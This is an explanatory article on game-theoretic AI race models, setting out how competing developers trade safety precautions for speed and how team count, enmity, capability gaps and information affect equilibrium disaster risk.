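# AI race models with a chosen safety level: the effects of many teams, enmity and winner-take-all prizes

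## The race as a game: teams, safety levels and payoffs

AI race models are mathematical games about competition between developers of artificial intelligence. Several teams, which may be companies or states, try to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Each team chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions make a disaster less likely, but they take time, so a careful team may lose to a careless one. A disaster harms every team, including the one that caused it. Researchers use these models to study how much safety a team will give up to finish first.

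In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open their analysis in *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. By September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was calling for slower progress and warning of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". These statements are weak evidence of what a company would do, because they depended on everyone else slowing down too, which did not happen. A race model starts from the situation the companies were in, where no team can bind the others.

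*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the founding model of that situation. It was an eight-page technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Most of what follows extends the model or departs from it.

Economists had by then modelled technology races for more than thirty years, usually as races for a patent. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, the first firm to make the discovery collects the value of the patent, and the other firms lose only what they spent on research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) stresses that the AI race differs because the winner's failure harms both the winner and the losers.

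### Capability, safety and the score

In the founding model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, which measures how far it would get in the race if it took no precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds a policy proposal on the model, interprets capability as a firm's talent, money and other resources. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the idea to states, whose capability might be economic output or military spending. Teams do not choose their capability. Each independently draws a random number between 0 and μ, the capability range, with every value equally likely.

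What a team does pick is its safety level s, a number from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Then comes a lottery. With probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, the AI works as intended. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster. A winner that chose 0.7 therefore leaves a 30% chance of disaster. The same number measures both how likely the project is to end well and how far the team falls back in the race. Scores can be negative, which has no special meaning, since only their order counts.

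The wider the capability range μ, the more the race to build the technology depends on skill and the less on cutting corners. Full precautions lower a team's score by one point, whatever μ is. If μ is 5, two teams' capabilities differ by more than one point in 64% of draws, and the weaker team then loses even if it takes no precautions and the stronger one takes all of them. If μ is 0.5, the gap is never more than half a point, so a weaker team can always overtake a fully cautious stronger one by dropping its own precautions.

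### Payoffs

In game theory, a payoff is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a player. Armstrong and colleagues give a team a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff lies between the two, at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad a rival's success is for the team.

| Outcome | Payoff to the winner | Payoff to each loser |
|---|---|---|
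| The winner's AI is safe | 1 | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 | 0 |

At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, as long as somebody wins safely. At e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues give the example of e = 0.4, where a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster, so that victory is worth 0.6 to the team. Enmity need not involve ill feeling. It can be low because finishing first brings no great advantage, or because a disaster would wreck a wider economy that the firms care about. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1, where teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave it outside their model.

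The zeros in the bottom row represent the shared danger. Armstrong and colleagues have in mind a catastrophe that destroys everything the race was for, but Bova and colleagues point out that the mathematics requires only a disaster that hits all the teams equally, such as an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology.

Because the race ends in a lottery, a team has to compare its options by expected payoff, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the winner's safety level is s, the winner's expected payoff is s × 1 = s, and each loser's is s × (1 − e). With s = 0.8 and e = 0.4, the winner expects 0.8 and each loser 0.48. A loser's expected payoff therefore depends on the winner's precautions, which the loser can't control. A team's own precautions affect the final level of risk only if it wins.

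### A race between two teams

In an example race between two teams, the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the laggard 0.6. Each team knows both capabilities, and enmity is at its maximum, e = 1. If both begin with full precautions, the leader scores −0.2 and the laggard −0.4, so the leader wins and there is no disaster. The leader's payoff is 1 and the laggard's is 0.

The laggard now has nothing to lose, because at e = 1 it values a safe victory by the leader no more than a disaster. If it lowers its safety level to 0.79, its score rises to −0.19, just ahead of the leader's, and its expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.79. The chance of disaster also rises from zero to 21%. The leader can retake the lead with a much smaller cut, to 0.98, and the laggard can then cut again.

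| Situation | Leader's safety (score) | Laggard's safety (score) | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader expects | Laggard expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take full precautions | 1.00 (−0.20) | 1.00 (−0.40) | Leader | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| The laggard cuts | 1.00 (−0.20) | 0.79 (−0.19) | Laggard | 21% | 0 | 0.79 |
| The leader answers | 0.98 (−0.18) | 0.79 (−0.19) | Leader | 2% | 0.98 | 0 |
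| The laggard cuts again | 0.98 (−0.18) | 0.77 (−0.17) | Laggard | 23% | 0 | 0.77 |
| After many more rounds | 0.50 (0.30) | 0.31 (0.29) | Leader | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

Each cut in safety makes sense for the team that makes it. Yet the teams finish in the same order in the last row as in the first, the laggard's expected payoff is still zero, and the leader's has halved. The teams stop undercutting each other only when the laggard has no safety left to give up. At that point the leader's safety level is about 0.2 and the chance of disaster is about 80%.

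Whether the laggard undercuts a fully careful leader depends heavily on the enmity, e. At e = 0.5, the laggard would get 0.5 by leaving the leader alone and 0.79 by undercutting it, so it would still undercut. At e = 0.1, it would get 0.9 by leaving the leader alone, and the race to the bottom would not start.

### Equilibrium, and what the teams know

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the example, full precautions on both sides are not an equilibrium, because the laggard gains by cutting its precautions. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the teams. Both might prefer another pair of choices but be unable to keep to it, because each would have a reason to deviate.

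In the original game, all the teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time. The steps in the table are only a way to find the Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach it through such steps, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. They calculate the equilibrium directly, but remark that one could model this process instead of "rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium".

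A team's choice also depends on what it knows, and Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under three information conditions. With public information, every team knows every team's capability, as in the example. With private information, a team knows only its own capability. It then needs a rule that assigns a safety level to each capability it might have, and it judges the rule by its average payoff across the capabilities its rivals might have. An equilibrium in such rules is called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. With no information, a team does not know even its own capability, so it can only choose a single safety level.

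The case of no information is the simplest to calculate. All the teams are then in the same position, and in the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues look for they all choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Before the race a team expects

(1/n) × s + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − e) × s

where the first part covers the chance that it wins and the second the chance that a rival does. With three teams, e = 0.5 and s = 0.9, this comes to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

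Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to a state in which teams do not know their own capability. Organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which routes led to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this condition as a lower bound on what states know, because in practice a state will have at least some understanding of how to build the technology. That seems to better describe today's developers, who release one working system after another, though they may still not know how far they are from the finish.

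Armstrong and colleagues compare the three conditions by their disaster risk, the probability of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have drawn. The example above is a single draw. If the laggard had drawn 0.1 instead of 0.6, it would have been much further behind, and the leader could have kept more of its precautions.

### Five simplifications

Armstrong and colleagues list several possible refinements in a footnote and judge that the simple model "is enough to gain useful insights". Bova and colleagues, whose conclusions rest on this model, take its simplicity as a sign that those conclusions may hold for a wide family of similar models. Later authors have tested this conjecture by changing the model's assumptions, five of which matter most.

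In this game, only the winner's safety level affects the risk, so a losing team can be reckless without harming anyone. This assumption fits a danger that arises when someone switches on the finished system, but it fits accidents during development poorly. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite one such accident, the anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory that killed people in Sverdlovsk. They also let the loser's precautions affect the risk. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain.

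The team with the best score is also certain to win. In the table, a lead of 0.01 brings the whole prize, just as a lead of 0.5 would, so such small cuts in safety are worth making. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this certainty a strong assumption, since research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes wins. They replace it with a contest function, a formula that turns the teams' performance into each team's probability of winning.

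Teams trade safety for speed at a fixed rate of one to one. Giving up 0.1 of safety always raises a team's score by 0.1, whether the team goes from 1.0 to 0.9 or from 0.2 to 0.1, and it always adds ten percentage points to the chance of disaster if that team wins. The model therefore has no precautions that give more safety than others for the same loss of speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety.

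Each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down, or threaten to speed up if the rival does. Much of the current debate about pacing AI development is about those moves, so this is perhaps the assumption furthest from the situation Hassabis and Amodei were discussing. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds of development, but safety is a yes-or-no choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment.

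Finally, the model assumes that all the teams feel the same enmity towards one another. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could differ from pair to pair, but they do not work out that case. If companies and states are in the same race, a single number has to represent both how an American company would feel about losing to a domestic competitor and how the US government would feel about losing to China.

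## How much safety teams choose in equilibrium

Armstrong and colleagues find the equilibrium for teams with no information or only private information by supposing that every team follows the same rule, then letting one team cut its safety level by a small amount, ε. If the team gains more than it loses, it will make the cut, so the rule is not an equilibrium. If it loses more than it gains, it would do better to add precautions. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are therefore equal, unless the teams already take full precautions.

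Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning. It also raises the chance of disaster, but the team bears that loss only in the races it would have won anyway, because a loser's precautions have no effect in this model. A team that is unlikely to win therefore gives up little by being careless.

### No information

In the symmetric equilibrium, all n teams choose the same safety level s. This subtracts the same amount from each team's capability, so the most capable team wins.

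If one team cuts its safety from s to s − ε, its score rises by ε. Before the cut, it won only if it was more capable than its best rival. Now it also wins if its capability is up to ε below that rival's. The team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, so it falls in this extra range with probability ε/μ. This holds for any number of rivals, since the team wins if it beats the best one.

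A win is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, s × e. The gain from the cut is therefore ε × s × e/μ. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The loss is ε/n. The remaining effects are proportional to ε², which is negligible when ε is small. Setting the gain equal to the loss and dividing by ε gives

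s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and the teams take full precautions. The disaster risk is then zero. Otherwise it is

1 − μ/(en)

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the equilibrium safety level is 0.5. A team that cuts its level by 0.01 wins about 51% of the time instead of 50%. The extra percentage point raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the added danger lowers it by 0.01/2 = 0.005, so the team has no reason to change its safety level.

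This test covers only small changes, but large ones would not raise the team's payoff in the example either. At a safety level of 0.5, the team expects a payoff of 0.25. If it dropped all precautions, it would win 87.5% of the time but cause a disaster every time it won, for a payoff of zero. If it took full precautions, it would win only 12.5% of the time, for a payoff of 0.125.

### Private information

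With private information, the rule is a function s(x) that gives a team's safety level for each capability x. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always gets a higher score, because a team whose extra capability made it less likely to win would discard some of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove the same property in their version of the game, which also includes luck.

The most capable team therefore wins again. A team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals have drawn less than x, which happens with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

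A cut of ε again raises the team's score by ε, but it is harder to see which rivals that is enough to overtake. A slightly more capable rival also takes slightly more precautions, so only part of its extra capability shows up in its score. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the score rises at the rate 1 − s′. The cut therefore lets the team overtake a rival that is up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable than itself. The probability that the best rival lies in this strip is

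(n − 1) × xⁿ⁻²/μⁿ⁻¹ × ε/(1 − s′)

As before, winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The loss from the cut is ε times the probability of winning anyway, or ε × (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the gain equal to the loss and cancelling the common factors leaves

s × e × (n − 1) = x × (1 − s′)

A straight line through zero solves this equation. If s = kx, then s′ = k, and the equation becomes k × e × (n − 1) = 1 − k. Solving for k gives

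s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

Teams with a capability of en − e + 1 or more take full precautions. The equation has other solutions, but their safety levels go to plus or minus infinity as capability approaches zero.

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. In the example race from the previous section, the team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the team with capability 0.6 chooses 0.3. The weakest teams take the fewest precautions because they rarely win, and so rarely suffer the consequences of their own carelessness.

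The disaster risk depends on how capable the winner is on average. The highest of n random draws between 0 and μ averages nμ/(n + 1), which is two thirds of the range for two teams and five sixths for five. As long as μ is below en − e + 1, no team reaches full precautions, and the disaster risk is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

For larger μ, a disaster is possible only if every team draws a capability below en − e + 1. This happens with probability ((en − e + 1)/μ)ⁿ, and the average chance of disaster in such races is 1/(n + 1). The disaster risk is the product:

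(en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ)

### Public information

When every team knows every team's capability, a small cut in safety either changes the winner for certain or does not change it at all, so Armstrong and colleagues use a different argument. They write Δ for the best team's lead in capability over the second best.

If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ, because it has to make up for its lower capability. It would then expect a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

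s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore keep a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. Teams further behind would have to cut even more, so they have even less reason to try. Armstrong and colleagues take this limit as the leader's equilibrium choice:

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least e

With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the lead is 0.2. At e = 1 the leader's safety level is 0.2, which is where the rounds of undercutting in the previous section ended. At e = 0.5 it is 0.4, and at e = 0.1 the leader takes full precautions. For a given e, the risk depends only on the lead, so two strong teams 0.01 apart run the same risk as two weak teams 0.01 apart.

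To get the disaster risk, one again needs an average. The n capabilities divide the range from 0 to μ into n + 1 pieces, which are equally long on average, and the lead is one of these pieces. The average lead is therefore μ/(n + 1). If μ is no greater than e, the lead can never be greater than e either, and the disaster risk is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

If μ is greater than e, some leads are large enough for full precautions. Averaging Δ/e would then count some safety levels as higher than 1, so the formula needs a correction that takes the excess out:

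1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

### The risks in numbers

The table gives the disaster risk at μ = 1, where full precautions set a team back by as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

| Enmity (e) | Teams (n) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
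| 0.5 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Most of these risks are above one half, although every team would rather avoid a disaster. They are lower with less enmity and, at this value of μ, with fewer teams. The single zero would become positive if μ were any lower, because en is 1 in that cell and teams take full precautions only when μ is at least en. At μ = 0.9 the risk there would be 10%.

At e = 1, the columns for private and public information are identical, even though the chance of disaster in individual races differs. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, it is 60% under private information and 80% under public information. If the weaker team had drawn 0.1 instead, the leader would still have chosen a safety level of 0.4 under private information, because it would not have known the other team's capability. Under public information, it would have seen its lead of 0.7, and the chance of disaster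 would have been 30%. Over all possible draws, these differences cancel out exactly when e = 1 and μ is at most 1.

The numbers are useful for comparing one race with another, but they are not forecasts, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety slows AI development.

### More than one equilibrium under public information

The argument for public information shows that the leader can safely go as high as Δ/e, but not that it will. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss other equilibria, and the argument below is not from their paper or the later ones. With two teams and enmity below 1, the game has a range of equilibria, and the one they report is the safest.

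In the example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, let e be 0.5. In the reported equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. Suppose instead that the leader chooses 0.3 and the laggard 0.1, so that both score 0.5, and assume for now that the leader wins ties. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.3. If it chose a higher safety level, it would lose to a rival with a safety level of 0.1, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.05. If it chose a lower one, it would still win, but with a more dangerous system. The laggard expects 0.15 from the leader's victory. If it lowered its own safety level to win, it would expect slightly less than 0.1. Neither team gains by changing its choice, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, with a 70% chance of disaster instead of 60%.

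The same reasoning works for any leader's safety level from Δ to Δ/e, capped at 1. Above Δ/e, the laggard would lower its own safety to overtake the leader. Below Δ, the laggard could not catch up even with no precautions, so the leader could be more careful and still win. Between these limits, the laggard's choice can keep the leader from raising its safety level without giving the laggard a reason to change that choice. At e = 1 the two limits coincide, so the problem disappears.

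The results depend heavily on the choice of equilibrium. If the leader always chose the lowest level, Δ, enmity would no longer affect the disaster risk, which would stay at its e = 1 value. In the table, the public-information risk for two teams at e = 0.5 would then be 0.67 instead of 0.42.

Games often have several equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* describes a research programme that looks for reasons to prefer some equilibria to others, prompted by the observation that Nash equilibrium does not always give a unique or compelling solution. One reason that applies here is weak dominance. A strategy is weakly dominated if another is at least as good whatever the opponents do, and better in at least one case. A sensible player has no reason to use the dominated strategy unless certain that the cases where the other does better will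 not arise.

The laggard's choice of 0.1 is weakly dominated by 0.2:

- If the leader's safety level is 0.3 or less, the laggard loses with either choice and gets the same payoff.
- If it is above 0.3 and up to 0.4, the laggard wins with 0.1 and gets 0.1. With 0.2 it loses, and gets half of the leader's safety level, which is at least 0.15.
- If it is above 0.4, the laggard wins with either choice, and 0.2 gives it twice as much.

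The laggard chooses a safety level of 0.1 even though it would rather lose to a leader at 0.3 than win with a system that has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. This choice is harmless to the laggard only because it is sure to lose.

The same problem arises in price competition. If two firms sell identical goods, which one makes for 6 and the other for 8, the usual textbook answer is that the lower-cost firm charges 8 and gets all the customers. But it could also be an equilibrium for the lower-cost firm to charge 7, if the other firm's price is about 7 as well. The other firm would lose money if it sold at that price, but it has no customers. *Bertrand without fudge* (Blume, 2003) showed that a continuum of prices is possible in equilibrium, and that only the textbook price survives when firms avoid weakly dominated strategies. The leader's safety level corresponds to the lower-cost firm's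 price. The leader wants as much safety as possible and the firm wants as high a price as possible, but both are limited by a rival's willingness to undercut them.

The laggard's choice of 0.2 is weakly dominated by levels just above it. Blume's solution to this problem for prices also works for the race. The laggard picks a safety level at random from a narrow band just above 0.2, say up to 0.21, and the leader chooses exactly 0.4. The leader then wins for certain, without any rule about ties. It does not choose more safety because even a small increase would bring a large chance of losing. Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, proved that, under mild assumptions, every equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies leads to the same price and the same seller. A similar proof shows that in every such equilibrium of the two-team race, the leader's safety level is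 Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower.

Adding luck gives a second defence of the reported equilibrium. In the game that Emery-Xu and colleagues study, the team with the lower score still has some chance of winning, so it has to consider what would happen if it won. They prove that the public-information game then has exactly one equilibrium in which teams do not randomise. As the role of luck shrinks towards zero, the leader's safety level in that equilibrium approaches Δ/e. In the same limit, their formulas for no information and private information approach those of Armstrong and colleagues for two teams, which is an independent check on the derivations.

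The step-by-step process that Armstrong and colleagues describe leads to the same outcome, at least if the teams start with full precautions. The laggard keeps undercutting while the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, and stops when the leader's level falls to Δ/e because it no longer has a reason to cut further.

These are good reasons to use Δ/e, as the later sections do, but they all assume that the leader judges the laggard correctly. A leader that wrongly believes its rival is reckless will lower its own safety towards Δ to protect its lead, making the race more dangerous than the formula implies.

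### The effect of the capability range

In all three conditions, a wider capability range makes the race safer. The next table shows this for two teams at maximum enmity.

| Capability range (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
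| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

This is because a cut in safety does less to raise a team's chance of winning when μ is large. Under no information, a cut of 0.1 raises that chance by about ten percentage points if μ is 1, but by about one point if μ is 10. The added chance of disaster is the same in both cases.

In this model, increasing μ never raises the average risk. Suppose that μ doubles, and that every team's capability doubles with it. The order of the teams doesn't change, so the same team wins. Its safety level doubles too, or reaches the maximum of 1, because each of the three formulas is proportional to capability, to the lead or to μ itself. The winner is therefore at least as careful as before in every possible race, so the average risk is no higher. Under no information, the risk falls as μ grows until it reaches zero at μ = en. Under the other two conditions it keeps falling but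 never reaches zero, because there is always some chance that all the teams are weak or that the top two are close together.

Bova and colleagues slightly overstate how safe a wide range is when they write that, with two teams and μ = 10, the winner has a better than 95% chance of taking full precautions. At e = 0.5, the value in their example, the winner's average safety level is 95%, but the leader takes full precautions in about 90% of races.

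At the other extreme, all three risk formulas approach 1 as μ approaches 0, because the teams are then almost equally capable and none has a protective lead. If μ is 0.01, a team that cuts its safety by slightly more than 0.01 below everyone else's is certain to win. Its rivals can do the same, so the teams undercut each other until almost no safety is left. With public information and maximum enmity, the leader's safety level can't be higher than 0.01, so the chance of disaster is at least 99% in every race. With lower enmity, the risk still approaches 1, but μ has to be smaller to bring it equally close. At e = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, two teams with public information still face a disaster risk of 97%.

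In this model, the disaster risk depends on the gaps between the teams' capabilities, not on how capable they are in absolute terms. If every team's capability rose by the same amount, and everyone knew it, all the scores would rise together and the risk would stay the same. The race becomes safer if progress widens the gaps, or if precautions lower a team's score by less relative to those gaps.

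Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change μ, because it depends largely on the technology. Their best suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Bova and colleagues interpret μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe, which suggests that making safety easier would also help. If full precautions set a team back by half a point instead of one point, the race would change as if μ had doubled. For two teams at maximum enmity, starting from μ = 1, this would lower the disaster risk from 0.67 to 0.42 under public information and to 0.33 under private information. Research that makes safety easier to achieve would therefore reduce the danger even if the teams remained just as hostile and eager to win.

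## Enmity: how bad it is to lose

Enmity (e) is a team's loss from a rival's safe victory as a share of its loss from a disaster. It is also the highest risk of disaster the team would accept to beat a fully careful rival. If the team's own safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, then at e = 0.3 a rival's safe victory is worth 0.7. The team would therefore rather win with any system whose chance of disaster is below 30% than let a fully careful rival win. Armstrong and colleagues think people have more influence over enmity than over the capability range.

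*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A tolerance of 10% corresponds to an enmity of only 0.1 if the rival's system is safe. A team will tolerate more risk if its rival is careless too. At e = 0.1, it would accept a risk of up to 19% to beat a rival whose own system had a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Many of the examples so far have used an enmity of 1, which is much more extreme.

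Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity between states might be high. The first is an existing rivalry. They suggest that the US government ignored some of the concerns of J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, partly because it feared a German atomic bomb, and that it would presumably have taken less risk if its competitor had been Britain. The second is that the technology might give the winner so much power that losing is dangerous. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world". A new fighter jet shifts the balance of power much less, so even bitter rivals have little reason to take safety risks to build one first.

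Distrust of a rival's values can have the same effect. A company may not be hostile to a competitor but still expect it to give a powerful AI the wrong aims. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also combines several motives in one variable, the winner's advantage, which covers hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly victory brings a military advantage. Using a single variable is convenient, but it hides the fact that better relations may do little for a state that would still be at the winner's mercy.

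### The effect on safety

A team's only reason to cut precautions is the difference in payoff between winning and losing, es, which grows with enmity. With no information, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), so doubling enmity halves safety once teams are below full precautions. For two teams with a capability range of 0.5, the safety level is 1 at e = 0.25, 0.5 at e = 0.5 and 0.25 at e = 1. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 therefore lowers the disaster risk by 25 percentage points, and halving it again lowers the risk by another 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar curve under public information. In races where a small lead almost guarantees victory, or where the loser's precautions matter about as much as the winner's, the risk rises steeply while enmity is still low, so a modest improvement in relations between bitter enemies may reduce the risk very little.

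With private information, reducing enmity helps less. As e approaches zero, each of the two teams chooses a safety level close to its own capability, and the disaster risk approaches 67% rather than zero. All the scores are then almost equal, so a team that added a few precautions would lose to much weaker rivals, which take fewer precautions. Even a team that hardly minds losing therefore has a reason to stay ahead of them.

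This remaining risk comes from the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. The weakest possible team is sure to lose, so it has no reason to be careful. In the game that Emery-Xu and colleagues study, the weakest team might win by luck, and safety rises to its maximum as enmity approaches zero.

### Enmity above 1

A team with enmity above 1 would rather see a disaster than a rival's safe victory. That preference is hard to imagine if the disaster destroys everything, but easier if it only leads to a ban on the technology. A company about to lose, for example, might prefer a ban to a rival's monopoly. The results below extend the founding model to this case and do not come from the published papers.

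With no information, the derivation does not require e to be 1 or less, so the formula μ/(en) still holds above 1 and safety keeps falling as e rises. The private-information formula also still holds. With two teams and no information, each team's expected payoff is s(1 − e/2). This is negative when e is above 2, so both teams would then prefer a certain disaster to the race.

With public information, the leader's safety level falls as enmity rises, but not below Δ, its lead in capability. The laggard cannot go below zero safety, so more enmity gives it no further way to compete. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.2 at both e = 1 and e = 10.

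The table gives the disaster risk for two teams with a capability range of 0.5.

| Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

In the last two rows public information is the safest condition, because the leader can see how much safety its lead allows.

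### Laggards that gamble

In the founding model, under public information, a hostile laggard makes the leader less careful but never causes a disaster itself, because it loses the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies a race in which the laggard can cause a disaster.

Two states pass through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each round, a state can wait or deploy any version it knows how to build. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race, but a state takes a greater risk by deploying the most powerful version it can build than by deploying one it understands better. At the third level, it has mastered the technology and can win without any risk. Enmity has the same meaning as in the founding model and is always below 1. Where there are several equilibria, Stafford and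 colleagues look at the one with the lowest disaster risk, so their results describe the best case.

Enmity raises the risk whenever it has any effect, while most other quantities in this model can raise or lower the risk, depending on the rest.

Enmity also determines whether a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. Suppose both states have reached the second level. If they wait until one of them masters the technology, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2. Deploying a less powerful version now ends the race with probability p, which includes a probability δ of disaster. Compared with waiting, deploying changes a state's expected payoff by pe/2 − δ. The states can therefore both wait if e is no higher than 2δ/p. If p is 12.5% and δ is 1%, the limit is 0.16.

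At moderate enmity, above this limit, tied states deploy the less powerful version. A laggard at the first level would have to take a greater risk to deploy the same capability, so it waits, and the race is safer while one state is behind. At high enmity, a laggard gambles if its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of winning. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely, so the overall risk falls. A laggard with almost no chance of winning still waits, however hostile it is. Stafford and colleagues expect that Britain would be unlikely to gamble this way to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

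In the founding model with public information, by contrast, a smaller lead never makes the race safer. The results differ because Stafford and colleagues let the laggard deploy a technology it does not yet understand. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for their concern, since a player's position in the race affected how often it chose unsafe development.

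### When safer technology raises the risk

In the same model, safety research that makes a dangerous technology safer can lead states to use it when they would otherwise have waited or used a weaker version. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a 21% risk of disaster, both states can wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy a less powerful version with a 5% risk. If research lowers the 21% risk to 16%, the only equilibrium is for both states to deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Given the other numbers in the example, the probability that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4% to about 17%.

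This result does not contradict the founding model, where the average risk never rises when precautions slow teams down less. That change lets a team be more careful without falling behind, whereas Stafford and colleagues consider research that makes the most reckless option less reckless. They suggest that researchers could instead work on the safety of less powerful versions, or hold back their findings until these reduce the danger substantially. Researchers have less need to hold back at high enmity, because states may already be deploying the most dangerous version, in which case making it safer reduces the risk.

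### Ways to lower enmity

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. They add that better coordination might let teams agree on more safety than they would choose in equilibrium.

Trust can lower enmity by making a team mind a rival's victory less. It can also make a team more confident that the rival will keep a promise, which the founding model leaves out but which any agreement needs. The model of Roussel and colleagues shows why both matter. Two states each choose either to pause or to race with a 15% risk of disaster. On the founding model's scale of enmity, their formulas imply that two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about the technology, behave as follows:

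- If e is below about 0.10, each state pauses even if the other races.
- Between about 0.10 and 0.39, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- Above about 0.39, each races even if the other pauses.

Lower enmity can thus make a pause possible, but in the middle range the states also need confidence in each other. That confidence is hard to maintain if neither can see what the other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When the firms can monitor each other only imperfectly, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will give up first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, finds that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop the technology.

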